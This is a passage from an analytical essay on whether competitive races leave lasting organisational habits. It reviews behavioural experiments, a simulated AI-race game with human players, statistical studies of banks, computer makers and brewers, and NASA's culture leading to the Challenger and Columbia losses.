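How long a trait lasts can also vary. Bisin and Moro discuss a study, defended by Voth, of medieval pogroms and later antisemitism in German cities. If pogroms happened where hatred was strongest, and stronger hatred lasts longer, the study measures persistence only in those cities. Historians of technology face the same difficulty because they mostly study extreme races. A trait that lasted decades after a wartime crash programme might fade within two years after a mild commercial contest.

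Whether a trait matters can depend on later events. Bisin and Moro point to research on European colonies in which better institutions affected economic development only once the Industrial Revolution arrived. A laboratory that got into the habit of skipping inspections during a race might likewise see no visible harm until a budget cut leaves it with older equipment and fewer staff, and an accident follows. The race and the cut would both be causes of the accident, and a laboratory with the same habit and a steady budget might never have one. The original estimate can still be correct, but this dependence on later events limits which organisations we can apply it to.

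### What would count against a disposition

Several findings would weaken the claim that a race left a lasting trait, provided the researcher had specified the trait and its expected half-life in advance:

- Haste falls as soon as pressure does, and returns to its level from before the race in long-time racers and latecomers alike.
- The coefficient on competitive history approaches zero as the measures of present pressure improve, without controls for deadlines that the organisation set itself.
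- Organisations founded during the race behave like others of the same age that face the same conditions.
- Staff resume the dropped checks once they have cleared the backlog, as in a capability trap.
- Records from before the race show the same haste.
- People who move to slower organisations soon work like their new colleagues. This counts against a personal habit, but the organisation they left could still have one.

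## Experiments on how people behave during and after competition

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to compete or not, end the competition at a known moment and then give everyone the same task. If those who competed still behave differently, selection cannot easily explain the difference, and continuing pressure can explain little of it. But the competitions are short and the stakes are small, and most of these experiments measure whether people cooperate, not whether they hurry or take risks.

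### Habits carried into a new game

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) tested whether people keep behaving in ways that earned them more under one set of rules after the rules change. Participants first played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players chose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player got 4 units if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 or 6 units, depending on the session, and the other player got nothing.

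In some sessions there was a 7/8 chance of another round with the same partner, and a lone defector got 5 units. Defecting gained a player 1 unit immediately, but if the partner then stopped cooperating, the defector lost 3 units in every later round, and an average of seven more rounds followed. In the other sessions the chance of another round was only 1/8 and a lone defector got 6 units. Defecting gained 2 units immediately, and the expected later loss was less than half a unit. Most players learned to make the choice that earned them more, so players in the longer games got used to cooperating and players in the shorter games got used to defecting.

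After about 50 rounds, which took less than 20 minutes, all 96 participants played several new games once each with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 units between themselves and someone who has no say. In the trust game, one player can hand over 50 units, which the experimenters triple, and the recipient decides how much to give back. The last row of the table comes from a repeat of the dictator game online with 237 Americans.

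| | After rules that rewarded cooperation | After rules that rewarded defection |
|---|---|---|
| Share given away, dictator game | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Share returned, trust game | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Share given away, dictator game online | 27.4% | 16.5% |

A dictator gains nothing by giving, so present incentives do not explain the gap. Revenge on former partners does not explain it either, because the recipients in the online version had not played the earlier game. In another laboratory experiment, with 122 people, those used to cooperating also paid more to punish strangers who had been selfish.

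The effect came mainly from people who relied on intuition. Peysakhovich and Rand gave everyone three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The 65 people who got at least one wrong showed a clear effect. The 31 who got all three right showed no significant effect, though one would be harder to detect in such a small group. If organisations are similar, a race would affect quick, everyday decisions more than those a committee discusses at length.

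The experimenters assigned rules to whole sessions rather than to individuals, and the main experiment had only six sessions. Its 96 participants therefore provide less independent evidence than 96 people assigned individually would, which makes the online repeat important. Everyone also played one of two versions of the first stage, so we cannot tell whether defecting made people meaner or cooperating made them more generous. Only the first effect would resemble damage done by a race.

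The experiment also did not measure how long the effect lasts. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two earlier studies in which players moved from rules that supported cooperation to rules that did not. Some cooperation carried over at first, but it soon fell to a very low level. But players who kept cooperating in those studies could see that they were losing money. In the one-off games, players learned no results until the end, so nothing corrected the habit, much as a habit of skipping inspections can go uncorrected.

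While a rule is in force, it can also affect activities it does not cover. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*, had groups play two identical games in which members could contribute to a common fund, and enforced contributions in only one. Cooperation also rose in the other game, by up to 30 to 40% of the increase in the enforced game. The experiment cannot show whether the effect persists after enforcement ends, because enforcement never stopped. But it suggests that if an organisation relaxes its standards for one urgent project, they may slip elsewhere.

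### Competitive pay

*The Flipside of Comparative Payment Schemes* (Buser and Dreber, 2016) reports an experiment that is closer to a race. In it, 1,700 people recruited online spent two minutes dragging sliders to the middle of a scale. Some earned 4 cents per slider, while others earned 16 cents per slider, but only if they beat three other people. Everyone then received 80 cents and chose how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among four people who had not competed against each other.

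People on the flat rate contributed 52 cents on average, and those who had competed contributed 46, about 12% less. In a version where competitors learned the result before contributing, losers contributed 42 cents and winners 44, so even the winners contributed less than people on the flat rate.

Competing may not have been the cause, though. In another group, a lottery picked one person in four to receive 16 cents per slider, regardless of how others scored, and this group contributed 45 cents. Buser and Dreber suggest the cause was priming, in which a cue brings an idea to mind and so influences the next decision. In a test on another 1,605 people, unscrambling sentences containing words such as "rivalry" reduced contributions by about 7 cents, but merely telling people they would be in a group of four throughout the study reduced them by about 8 cents.

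Other evidence makes priming a less certain explanation. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin (2018), in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated a well-known 2003 experiment on competitive cues with a larger sample and could not reproduce its findings. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry for the original, *The perceptual push*. This does not cast doubt on the fall in contributions itself. But if a few words can have as large an effect as a contest, the effect probably depends on what people have in mind and would fade once they thought about something else, though an organisation could sustain it by talking constantly about winning.

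Unlike the previous two experiments, *Competition and subsequent risk-taking behaviour* (Filippin and Gioia, 2018) tested whether competition makes people accept more risk. It varied how competitive a task was while keeping the financial incentives equivalent. Competition made people slightly more averse to risk afterwards, but the effect was not significant. Men who lost became more cautious than men who had received the same low payment by chance. Winning did not make men bolder, and women's average behaviour did not change. A single tournament therefore did not make people more willing to take risks, though a technology race still might.

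### Fishermen on a lake and at sea

Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013), in *Rise and fall of competitiveness in individualistic and collectivistic societies*, studied people who had competed for years. In the Brazilian state of Bahia, fishermen on a lake go out alone in small boats and compete for the best spots, prices and trading partners. Fishermen at the sea, about 50 kilometres away, work in crews because their nets are so heavy. The two groups have similar incomes and schooling.

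The researchers asked 289 fishermen to throw a tennis ball ten times into a bucket three metres away. Each man first chose whether to earn one unit of money per successful throw, or three units per successful throw if he outscored an unknown opponent and nothing if he scored less. Of the lake fishermen, 45.6% chose to compete, compared with 27.6% of the sea fishermen.

Beginners on the lake and at sea were almost equally willing to compete. The gap widened with experience, because willingness to compete rose among lake fishermen and fell among sea fishermen, and it became statistically significant at about 17 years of work. Among men with at least 20 years' experience, 54.4% of lake fishermen and 21.3% of sea fishermen chose to compete.

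Less competitive men may have been more likely to leave fishing, but this probably explains only a small part of the trend. They had a reason to leave, since lake fishermen who chose to compete earned almost 50% more from fishing than those who did not. But if 35 of every 100 beginners are willing to compete, about 36 of the 100 would have to leave, all of them unwilling, for departures alone to raise that share to 54%. In fact, 39.5% of the lake fishermen who moved away or stopped fishing were willing to compete, compared with 46.2% of the rest, and the difference was not significant.

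Leibbrandt and colleagues also tested women in both places who did not fish. About 15% of them chose to compete in each place, which suggests that the work made the difference, not the local culture. The researchers saw each man only once, so the veterans may have differed from today's beginners when they started, decades earlier. That would explain the pattern only if older generations had been more competitive on the lake and less competitive at the sea.

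Competition may also have affected how the fishermen treated each other. In a companion study, *Ode to the Sea*, Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List (2016) found that the sea fishermen trusted and cooperated more than those on the lake. In a lottery experiment, willingness to take risks was unrelated to years of experience in either place. Decades of daily competition seem to have made the lake fishermen keener to compete but not more willing to take risks.

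The study by Leibbrandt and colleagues shows that a working habit can carry over from fishing into an unrelated task, throwing a ball. It does not show that the habit survives the end of the competition, because the men on the lake were still competing when the researchers arrived. Testing that would require fishermen who had moved from the lake to the sea, and the researchers did not meet any.

### A simulated AI race

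*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the subject of AI labs. Pairs of strangers played online as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payment. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further by the end received 100 units, worth £2, or each player received 50 if they tied.

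A player who won or tied after making Unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Against a rival who always played Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win, which doubled the prize from 50 to 100 units. Even with the 90% maximum, that one choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback.

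The researchers had preregistered their main hypotheses. They expected less Unsafe play with a 90% maximum than with 60%, but the rates were almost identical, at 56.4% and 55.8%. Players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices. In the group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, the rate was 64.0%, so players did respond to large differences in risk.

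After seeing those null results, the researchers ran exploratory regressions on 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. In one of them, the rival's last move was by far the strongest predictor of a player's choice. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe, the chance of choosing Unsafe rose to about 70% if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. It stayed at 50% if the player's own last move had been Unsafe, and rose to about 55% if the player's first-round choice had been Unsafe, though this last effect was only marginally significant.

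Most of this behaviour looks like a response to present pressure. If Unsafe play were habit-forming, a player who had just chosen it should have been more likely to choose it again, whatever the rival did. The first choice is better evidence of a disposition, because it predicted behaviour many rounds later. But players made that choice before they had any experience of the race, so it must have reflected either a tendency they already had or their judgement of the opening. It may also have affected later play partly through the rival, who responded to an Unsafe opening with Unsafe play and so provoked more of it.

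In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect of the rival's last move was smaller and narrowly missed significance, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to repeat it. These results may differ because, when two players draw each other into Unsafe play early on, this model counts much of the result as a feature of the pair. The size of the response to rivals is therefore uncertain, but neither regression shows any sign of a growing habit.

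The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both sides had just played Safe. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

After the race, the players only completed a short survey about their reasons and their familiarity with such games, and no group played without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han can therefore show how people behave under competitive pressure, but not whether a disposition remains after the pressure ends.

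### From minutes to years

The experiments provide fairly good evidence for one part of the claim about races, that behaviour rewarded in one setting can carry over into another where it is not. They provide much weaker evidence that competition leaves people more willing to take risks. Filippin and Gioia found no such change after a short contest, and Leibbrandt and colleagues found none after decades of work. But an engineer who doesn't enjoy risk can still skip a safety check because checking has come to seem unimportant, and none of these studies measured that change in attitude.

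These studies differ from real races most in duration. Peysakhovich and Rand changed people's behaviour in under 20 minutes but tested them immediately afterwards. The fishermen's competitiveness took many years to diverge, and their circumstances never changed. Neither study covers competition that lasts for years and then ends, as a real race does.

Organisations could keep a habit for much longer than individuals do, because their tools, routines and managers help preserve it. The norm that Jacobs and Campbell introduced persisted as group members were replaced, but it had not arisen from competition. But inspections or an outside regulator can lead organisations to correct habits that individuals would keep.

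A more direct experiment would have some people race against each other in pairs while others did the same work alone. Everyone would then do a new task alone, once on the same day and again a month later. Skipping a check in this task would save a little effort. If the racers skipped more checks than the others on the first day but not a month later, any longer-lasting haste in organisations would probably come from their routines, tools and choice of staff.

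## Statistical evidence from banks, computer makers and brewers

Company records cover far longer periods than experiments do. Trade directories and regulators' files list thousands of firms year by year, so researchers can count the rivals each firm has ever faced and test whether that history affects what happens to it later. But these studies record only crude outcomes: whether a firm survived, how fast it grew, which markets it entered or how much money it lost. None of them asked managers about their attitude to risk, so researchers can only infer it from what the firms did.

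### Red Queen competition

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen used this image in 1973 to describe species that evolve in response to one another, and William Barnett of Stanford later applied it to firms.

Suppose a bank loses customers because the only other bank in town has started opening on Saturdays. Its managers look for a remedy, such as cheaper loans, and stop when they find one that is good enough. Then the other bank loses customers and has to do the same. After ten rounds both banks are much better run, yet neither has gained on the other. A third bank that spent those years alone in a remote town had no reason to improve and would struggle against either.

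The theory predicts that a firm that has faced more competition is less likely to fail than a similar firm that has faced less, and is also a more dangerous rival. Both predictions imply that competition leaves a lasting trait, but that trait is competence, not haste.

### Old competition and new competition in Illinois

Barnett and Morten Hansen tested the theory in 1996 on the failure rates of Illinois banks. They expected recent competition to protect a bank and competition in the distant past to harm it, because lessons learned against old rivals may be wrong for new ones. Researchers call this a competency trap, in which a firm keeps using a method it has become good at even though a better one now exists. The estimates supported both expectations. Facing many different generations of rivals also made a bank more likely to fail, presumably because adjusting to each was costly.

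Barnett and Pontikes spell out a model of this kind:

failure rate = baseline rate × exp(aK + rR + dD)

The baseline rate allows for factors such as the firm's size, years in the market and current number of rivals. K is the number of different rivals the firm has ever faced. R and D are its recent and distant competition, measured in competitor-years, so ten rivals for one year count as 10. For competition n years ago, a share of 1/√n counts as recent and the rest as distant. Under the theory, a should be positive and r negative. If there is a competency trap, d is positive.

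The table shows what this means if r is −0.02 and d is 0.01, which are invented values.

| When the firm faced ten rivals for a year | Share counted as recent | Share counted as distant | Effect on its failure rate today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ago | 100% | 0% | −18% |
| 4 years ago | 50% | 50% | −5% |
| 9 years ago | 33% | 67% | none |
| 25 years ago | 20% | 80% | +4% |

With these values, a hard year protects a firm for almost nine years and then starts to hurt it. If firms just forgot what they had learned, the effect would shrink to zero and stay there. The harm from old competition therefore suggests that the Illinois banks had kept something from it for too long. Habits formed in a technology race could likewise help an organisation until conditions change and hinder it afterwards. But failure rates don't show what the banks had kept, which might have been a way of working or a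 set of branches in the wrong places.

Part of the apparent harm could come from the formula. The share 1/√n falls slowly, so competition from nine years ago still counts as one-third recent. If the real benefit disappeared after two years, R would still include older competition as if it helped, and the estimate of d might be positive only because it offsets that excess. The effects of R and D are also hard to separate, because a firm with a lot of one usually has a lot of the other. Among the computer makers that Barnett and Pontikes studied, the correlation between them was about 0.9. In a simple regression on just these two measures, that would make the margin of error on each estimate 2.3 times as large as if they were unrelated. The model cannot give a half-life either, since it assumes that distant competition matters for ever.

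Growth rates in Illinois show a similar pattern. Barnett and Sorenson (2002), in *The Red Queen in organizational creation and development*, studied the thousands of retail banks that operated in the state between 1900 and 1993. Red Queen competition led some banks to grow quickly and put heavy pressure on their rivals. It also seemed to make banks more prone to competency traps, which eventually slowed their growth and let new banks into the market. This is useful support but not an independent test, because it comes from the same state and industry.

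Hard disk drive makers were in something much closer to a technology race. They competed to fit more data onto smaller disks, and a firm that was late with a new drive might find no buyers for it. Between 1956 and 1998 the industry had 171 makers worldwide. Competition that a maker had faced while small lowered its later failure rate. The estimated benefit of competition faced while large was less than a third as big and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This may be because large firms can often shelter their staff from rivals. If traits form in the same way, a race should have a stronger lasting effect on a small laboratory than on a division of a large company. However, the two estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

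### Computer makers in a new market

Barnett and Pontikes came closer to measuring an appetite for risk. They used records of 2,602 American firms that had made general-purpose computers. Some made midrange machines, smaller than mainframes but larger than microcomputers. Only two firms specialised in microcomputers in 1975, but 535 did by 1990, and each midrange maker had to decide whether to enter the new market.

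Barnett and Pontikes found that firms that had survived more competition in midrange computers were more likely to enter another market, even though doing so was especially dangerous for them. They attribute this willingness to a success bias, in which managers mistake skill at making and selling midrange computers for skill at changing the organisation.

This is the best evidence in these studies for a lasting appetite for risk. The analysis controlled for the current number of rivals in each market, the firm's size, its years in the market and the state of the economy, so a crowded midrange market does not easily explain why the veterans moved. But the number of rivals measures only part of the pressure on a firm. If profits on midrange machines were collapsing, moving may have been the least bad choice, and the veterans may have been the firms that could afford it.

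A high failure rate also doesn't prove that the managers were reckless. A venture that fails four times in five is still a good bet if it returns ten times its cost when it succeeds. "Failure" here includes any departure from the microcomputer market, so a firm that tried microcomputers for three years and went back to its old business counts the same as one that went bankrupt. A firm that sold itself to a much larger company usually counts too.

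Barnett and Pontikes did not observe what managers believed, and they acknowledge that a bias of this kind is visible only indirectly, through the moves that firms make. They also predicted that recent competition would encourage entry more than distant competition, which would mean that managers' confidence fades as their victories get older. The result suggests how a race might make managers overrate their organisation, but the competition in midrange computers was still going on when these firms moved, so it does not show what managers do once a race is over.

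### Firms founded in a crowd

Other researchers have asked whether competition at the time of founding affects an organisation for life. They measure competition by density, the number of organisations in a market. As density rises, failure rates at first fall and then rise. The encyclopedia entry *Organizations, Demography of* gives the standard explanation that people come to take a new kind of organisation for granted, which helps every organisation of that kind, but growing competition eventually outweighs this benefit.

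Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan proposed a further effect, density delay, in 1989. They argued that firms founded in a crowded market fail at a higher rate for as long as they exist, even if the market later becomes less crowded. Money and good staff are scarce when such a firm starts, so it relies on improvised routines or settles for customers that nobody else wants, and it never fully recovers.

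Density delay matters to the question about races because it separates competition at founding from competition now. If the effect is real, a temporary condition can permanently weaken an organisation. In the theory, however, that weakness comes from scarcity. A laboratory founded in a race with generous government funding may have many rivals but no shortage of money, so the theory does not clearly apply to it.

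Later tests have had mixed results. *Imprinting and Inertia* (2015) refined the idea with data on motorcycle makers in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia. It predicted that old incumbents would put more pressure on newcomers than young ones would, and that newcomers would have an easier time if incumbents had to spread their efforts over several generations of entrants. The data supported this in three countries but conflicted with it in Australia, perhaps because of the industry's unusual history there. Among makers of hard disk drives, the number of rivals at founding had no detectable effect on later failure. HKUST's *How gestation and birth affect survival organizations* (2010) describes research that follows firms from before they open, and raises the possibility that a crowded start sometimes improves their chances of survival.

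Swaminathan (1996), in *Environmental conditions at founding and organizational mortality*, found a very different pattern in industries such as brewing and newspapers. Firms with a hard start failed more often at first but less often later, a finding that Wang and Xie cited. Swaminathan called this pattern trial by fire and attributed it to the early failure of frail firms and to learning across the whole population of firms.

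Density delay and trial by fire make opposite predictions about the later life of a firm that had a hard start, but both could occur together if a crowded market harms every new firm a little and kills the weakest. Studies of density delay would then underestimate the damage to each surviving firm, because the weakest firms would already be gone. The studies could also overestimate the damage if crowded markets attract weaker founders, whose firms would have failed more often anyway.

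Whether a hard start helps or harms a firm may also depend on what comes next. D. Carrington Motley, quoted in the Strategic Management Society's *Why do so many businesses fail*, argues that a firm's performance after the market changes depends on the internal processes it formed at founding. On this view, a brewery founded in a price war might do well in the next price war and badly in a boom, and we would learn little from an average over both.

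### How selection can look like learning

Selection alone can produce trial by fire. In this example, no firm ever changes. One cohort of 1,000 firms is founded at the start of a three-year race, and another of the same size is founded in a quiet market. Half of each cohort is sturdy and half is frail. In a normal year, 4% of sturdy firms and 20% of frail firms fail. In a race year, 8% of sturdy firms and 50% of frail firms fail.

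| Year | Race cohort: firms at start of year | Race cohort: share failing | Quiet cohort: firms at start of year | Quiet cohort: share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 29% | 1,000 | 12% |
| 2 | 710 | 23% | 880 | 11% |
| 3 | 548 | 18% | 781 | 11% |
| 4 | 452 | 6% | 698 | 10% |
| 10 | 321 | 5% | 413 | 7% |

The race ends after year 3, and both cohorts then face the same conditions. The survivors of the race fail less often only because it removed most of the frail firms, though they look as if they have learned from hardship.

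Now suppose that the sturdy firms are sturdy because they are quick. They skip 20 safety checks per 100, the frail firms skip 5, and no firm ever changes its rate. Both cohorts begin with an average of 12.5 skipped checks. At the start of year 4, the average is 17.9 in the race cohort and 14.5 in the quiet cohort. By year 10, the averages are 19.2 and 17.6. The gap shrinks because careful firms keep failing in the quiet cohort, where more of them are left. A researcher who saw only these averages would wrongly conclude that the race had made firms hastier by 3.4 checks per 100, and that this effect had halved in about six years.

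Counting each firm's skipped checks from the beginning would expose the mistake. Studies of failure rates have no equivalent measure, because a firm fails only once and nobody observes how sturdy it was before. The Red Queen studies have the same problem. The theory treats learning and selection as parts of one process, and either would make firms that had faced more competition less likely to fail. Evidence for Red Queen competition therefore does not necessarily show that competition changed any firm.

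The harm from long-past competition is harder to explain by selection alone. If selection were the only process, that competition should also have left stronger banks, which would have been less likely to fail. The Illinois finding is therefore more valuable than the better-known half of the theory, despite doubts about how precisely anyone can estimate the effect.

### Banks in two crises

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its domestic debt. Investors rushed into safe assets, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost 44% of its capital in a month. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) examined whether the American banks that suffered most in that crisis did better or worse in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. A bank that had learned from the experience should have done better. Some bankers believed they had learned, including the chief executive of Lehman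 Brothers, who had also been in charge in 1998. He said "We learned a ton in '98" in 2008, before Lehman went bankrupt that September.

For each of the 347 banks in the study, Fahlenbrach and colleagues measured the fall in its share price from 3 August 1998 to its lowest point that year, and its return from July 2007 to December 2008. Each extra percentage point lost in 1998 went with an extra loss of 0.66 points a year in the second crisis. By the end of 2009, 7.5% of the banks had failed, and the chance of failure was about 5 percentage points higher for a bank whose 1998 return had been 12.5 points (one standard deviation) worse.

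Most of this pattern comes from the banks that did worst in 1998. Only the worst fifth had significantly lower returns in the second crisis than the best fifth, by about 17 points a year after controls. When Fahlenbrach and colleagues used a method that gives less weight to extreme cases, the relationship was still large, but across all the banks it was no longer significant at the usual level. The smaller half of the banks had lost just as much in 1998, but only among the larger half did those losses predict later performance. Large banks may have expected a government rescue, which would be an incentive at the time rather than a lasting trait, or they may be harder to change.

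A bank could have this weakness for years while its results looked normal. Losses in 1998 did not predict returns between July 2005 and December 2006, and returns over a similar period in 1997 did not predict losses in 2007 and 2008. If unsafe habits follow the same pattern, a laboratory's clean record in an easy year is weak evidence that it is safe.

The chief executive's personality does not seem to explain the pattern. About 43% of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006, and the relationship between the two crises was no different for them. As in the Stanford firms, the trait seems to have outlasted changes in leadership, although a board could have replaced one bold chief executive with another.

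It is harder to tell whether the lasting trait was a culture or a business model. Fahlenbrach and colleagues favour the business model, although a summary of the published version in Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2012) also allows for a persistent "risk culture". They examined the 51 banks that were in the worst third in both crises. If the crises had been unrelated, there would have been about 39, so the persistence is real but far from complete.

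| Average share of liabilities | The 51 banks, 1997 | Other banks, 1997 | The 51 banks, 2006 | Other banks, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term funding | 27% | 9% | 18% | 8.5% |
| Customer deposits | 59% | 84% | 65% | 79% |

Short-term funding is dangerous in a crisis because lenders can refuse to renew it. The 51 banks also had about 30% more leverage, meaning more assets for each dollar of shareholders' money. They had grown faster, by 45% in the three years before the first crisis and by 70% before the second.

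Shareholders may have wanted the banks to take these risks. Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that the expected gains could have outweighed the higher risk of failure. In that case, the banks took risks in 2006 because doing so was still profitable, and the cause was continuing pressure. But adding short-term funding in 2006 to the analysis did not change the effect of the 1998 losses, and adding recent growth reduced it by only a quarter, so something else had persisted. It could have been a culture, a system of bonuses or a type of customer. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, whom Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite, found that pay practices in the late 1990s help to explain how banks performed in the later crisis.

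The difference in short-term funding between the 51 banks and the others fell from 18 percentage points to 9.5 in nine years, which implies a half-life of about ten years. That is close to the nine-year half-life of management practices in the Indian weaving plants. This estimate is probably too long for a typical bank, because selecting banks that did badly in both crises tends to favour those that had changed least. The sample also leaves out banks that disappeared between 1998 and 2006, some of which may have been the most reckless.

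Fahlenbrach and colleagues add that they cannot rule out some learning. After 1998, a bank might have bought assets that seemed safer and been unlucky when they collapsed. The study also provides no evidence on how the weak banks became weak. It starts with the 1998 crisis and does not measure how much competition each bank had faced before then, so it cannot connect the trait to a race.

Goldman Sachs's experience suggests why a business model can be slow to change even when someone wants to change it. According to a book that Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite, an executive there was determined after the 1998 crisis that the bank should never again depend on short-term funding, but got permission to lengthen its borrowing only in 2004, six years later.

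## NASA after the Moon race

Researchers can follow NASA's history from the start, which they could not do with the weak banks. The United States created the agency in 1958 in response to the Soviet Union's Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In 1961 President Kennedy told NASA to reach the Moon by the end of the decade, although it had only 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. It succeeded in July 1969. It later lost two Space Shuttles and their crews, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003. Both times, engineers had known for years about the fault that caused the accident.

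Three well-known accounts disagree about what happened to the culture NASA formed during the Moon race. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia said it was still in place. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, argued that a shortage of money had turned it into a different culture. Howard McCurdy, who has written several books on NASA, argued that it had decayed.

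### When the pressure fell

*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, sets out NASA's budgets. The figures below are in 2002 dollars.

| Fiscal year | NASA budget |
|---|---|
| 1965 | $24.7 billion |
| 1975 | $10.1 billion |
| 1985 | $11.6 billion |
| 1993 | $17.1 billion |
| 2000 | $14.2 billion |
| 2002 | $14.9 billion |

NASA's budget fell by 59% between 1965 and 1975. Its share of federal spending dropped from almost 4% at the height of Apollo, the Moon programme, to about 1% or less from the early 1970s. Apollo employed some 400,000 people at its peak in the mid-1960s, most of them through contractors, and the number was already falling before the landing.

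These figures show that politicians cared less about winning, but not that work at NASA became easier. An agency that loses half its money but keeps most of its ambitions may face more production pressure, where the need to deliver output or meet a schedule competes with safety work. This happened to the Shuttle programme in the 1990s. Its budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Its workforce, including contractors, shrank from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of civil servants fell by more than half.

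It is also unclear when the race ended. The Moon landing decided who got there first, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that competition with the Soviet Union remained NASA's main source of political support until the Cold War ended in the late 1980s. On that view, Challenger was lost during the rivalry, so only the loss of Columbia is evidence of what NASA was like without it.

### Did the Apollo culture survive?

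In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's history and culture as much weight as the physical cause of the accident. That cause was a piece of insulating foam that broke off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. According to the report, the board's 13 members had a staff of more than 120 and help from about 400 NASA engineers, and they held more than 200 formal interviews.

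The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that Apollo had created a "can-do" culture of persisting at seemingly impossible tasks. People in this culture accepted some risk and failure as inevitable in space, but valued attention to detail above all else. Praise for the Moon landing then strengthened their faith in their own methods. They came to see NASA as a "perfect place", a phrase the board took from the scholar Brewer, and stopped listening to outsiders. After the Challenger accident, NASA appointed new directors at three of its centres and moved control of the Shuttle to headquarters, but the board concluded that the culture "remained intact".

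A trait could plausibly last the 34 years from the Moon landing to the Columbia accident. Under the earlier staff-turnover formula, if 5% of the staff are new each year and newcomers take on half of the trait, 42% of it would remain after that time. If 10% are new each year, 17% would remain.

A White House committee under the aerospace executive Norman Augustine complained in 1990 that NASA ignored criticism, as the board did later. The two complaints are fair evidence that NASA was overconfident for a long time, at least from the 1980s. They are weaker evidence that the race caused it, since the board traced the overconfidence largely to the praise that followed the landing. An agency that had reached the Moon easily, without a rival, might have become just as overconfident.

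Overconfidence is also different from haste. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that inadequate concern about faults, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure, all present in the Challenger years, "had returned" by 2003. These practices must therefore have gone away for a time, and a disposition that had lasted since Apollo does not by itself explain why they went away and came back. Money and deadlines explain it more easily.

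The word "culture" causes a further problem. The political scientist Todd La Porte, in his chapter of *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, Brown and La Porte, 2006), calls it a "slippery concept" and warns that it is hard to tie to anything observable. He still uses it, for want of a better word, to mean the norms, perceptions and informal traditions of people who work with hazardous systems. The board's definition was broader and included an organisation's practices. That makes the board's argument partly circular, because ignoring a warning is then both an effect of the culture and part of the evidence that the culture exists.

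### How faults became normal

Vaughan's best-known idea is the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier ones did no visible harm. She developed it in a 1996 book on Challenger, and writers on AI safety have since borrowed it. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and the fuel tank was not supposed to shed foam, but both happened almost from the first flight.

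| | O-rings | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | Erosion on the second Shuttle flight | Debris on the first flight, after which more than 300 heat-resistant tiles needed replacing |
| Why engineers accepted it | They calculated that the seal could tolerate more damage | They already expected to repair tiles between flights |
| Late warning | In January 1985, after three very cold nights, gas got past the first ring and reached the second | In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters |
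| Response | They thought such cold was unlikely to recur and put off collecting temperature data | Managers set the deadline for a fix after the next launch, then moved it until after Columbia's flight |

In Vaughan's account, the people involved followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble. The Shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and something unexpected happened on every mission. When a fault appeared, engineers inspected the damage, worked out how much more the part could take and declared the next flight safe. Each decision became the starting point for the next. A flight without damage often followed one with damage, which suggested that the problem was under control. Unusually bad damage seemed to come from freak conditions. Once damage had become common, engineers took it only as a sign that the Shuttle was behaving as predicted.

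Engineers who treated safe landings after foam loss as proof of safety were relying on weak evidence. The foam that destroyed Columbia came from a ramp near the front of the tank, where a strut joined it to the Shuttle. Investigators later found that foam had come off this ramp on seven flights, including Columbia's last. NASA had noticed only four of the six earlier cases, all of which ended safely. If each loss had a one-in-seven chance of destroying the Shuttle, four harmless losses in a row would still happen 54% of the time.

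The same pattern of thinking shaped the last decisions before each accident. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because of the cold. Thirty-four people in three places discussed the recommendation for two and a half hours. NASA normally required proof that a launch was safe, but this time the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, and they lacked the temperature data, which nobody had treated as urgent. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing, but managers refused, partly because the request had not gone through the proper channels.

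Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's layers hide the seriousness of a problem. Senior managers depended on project engineers for information. When they learned of a fault, they also received an analysis concluding that it was acceptable. Reviewers who should have questioned that analysis confirmed it instead.

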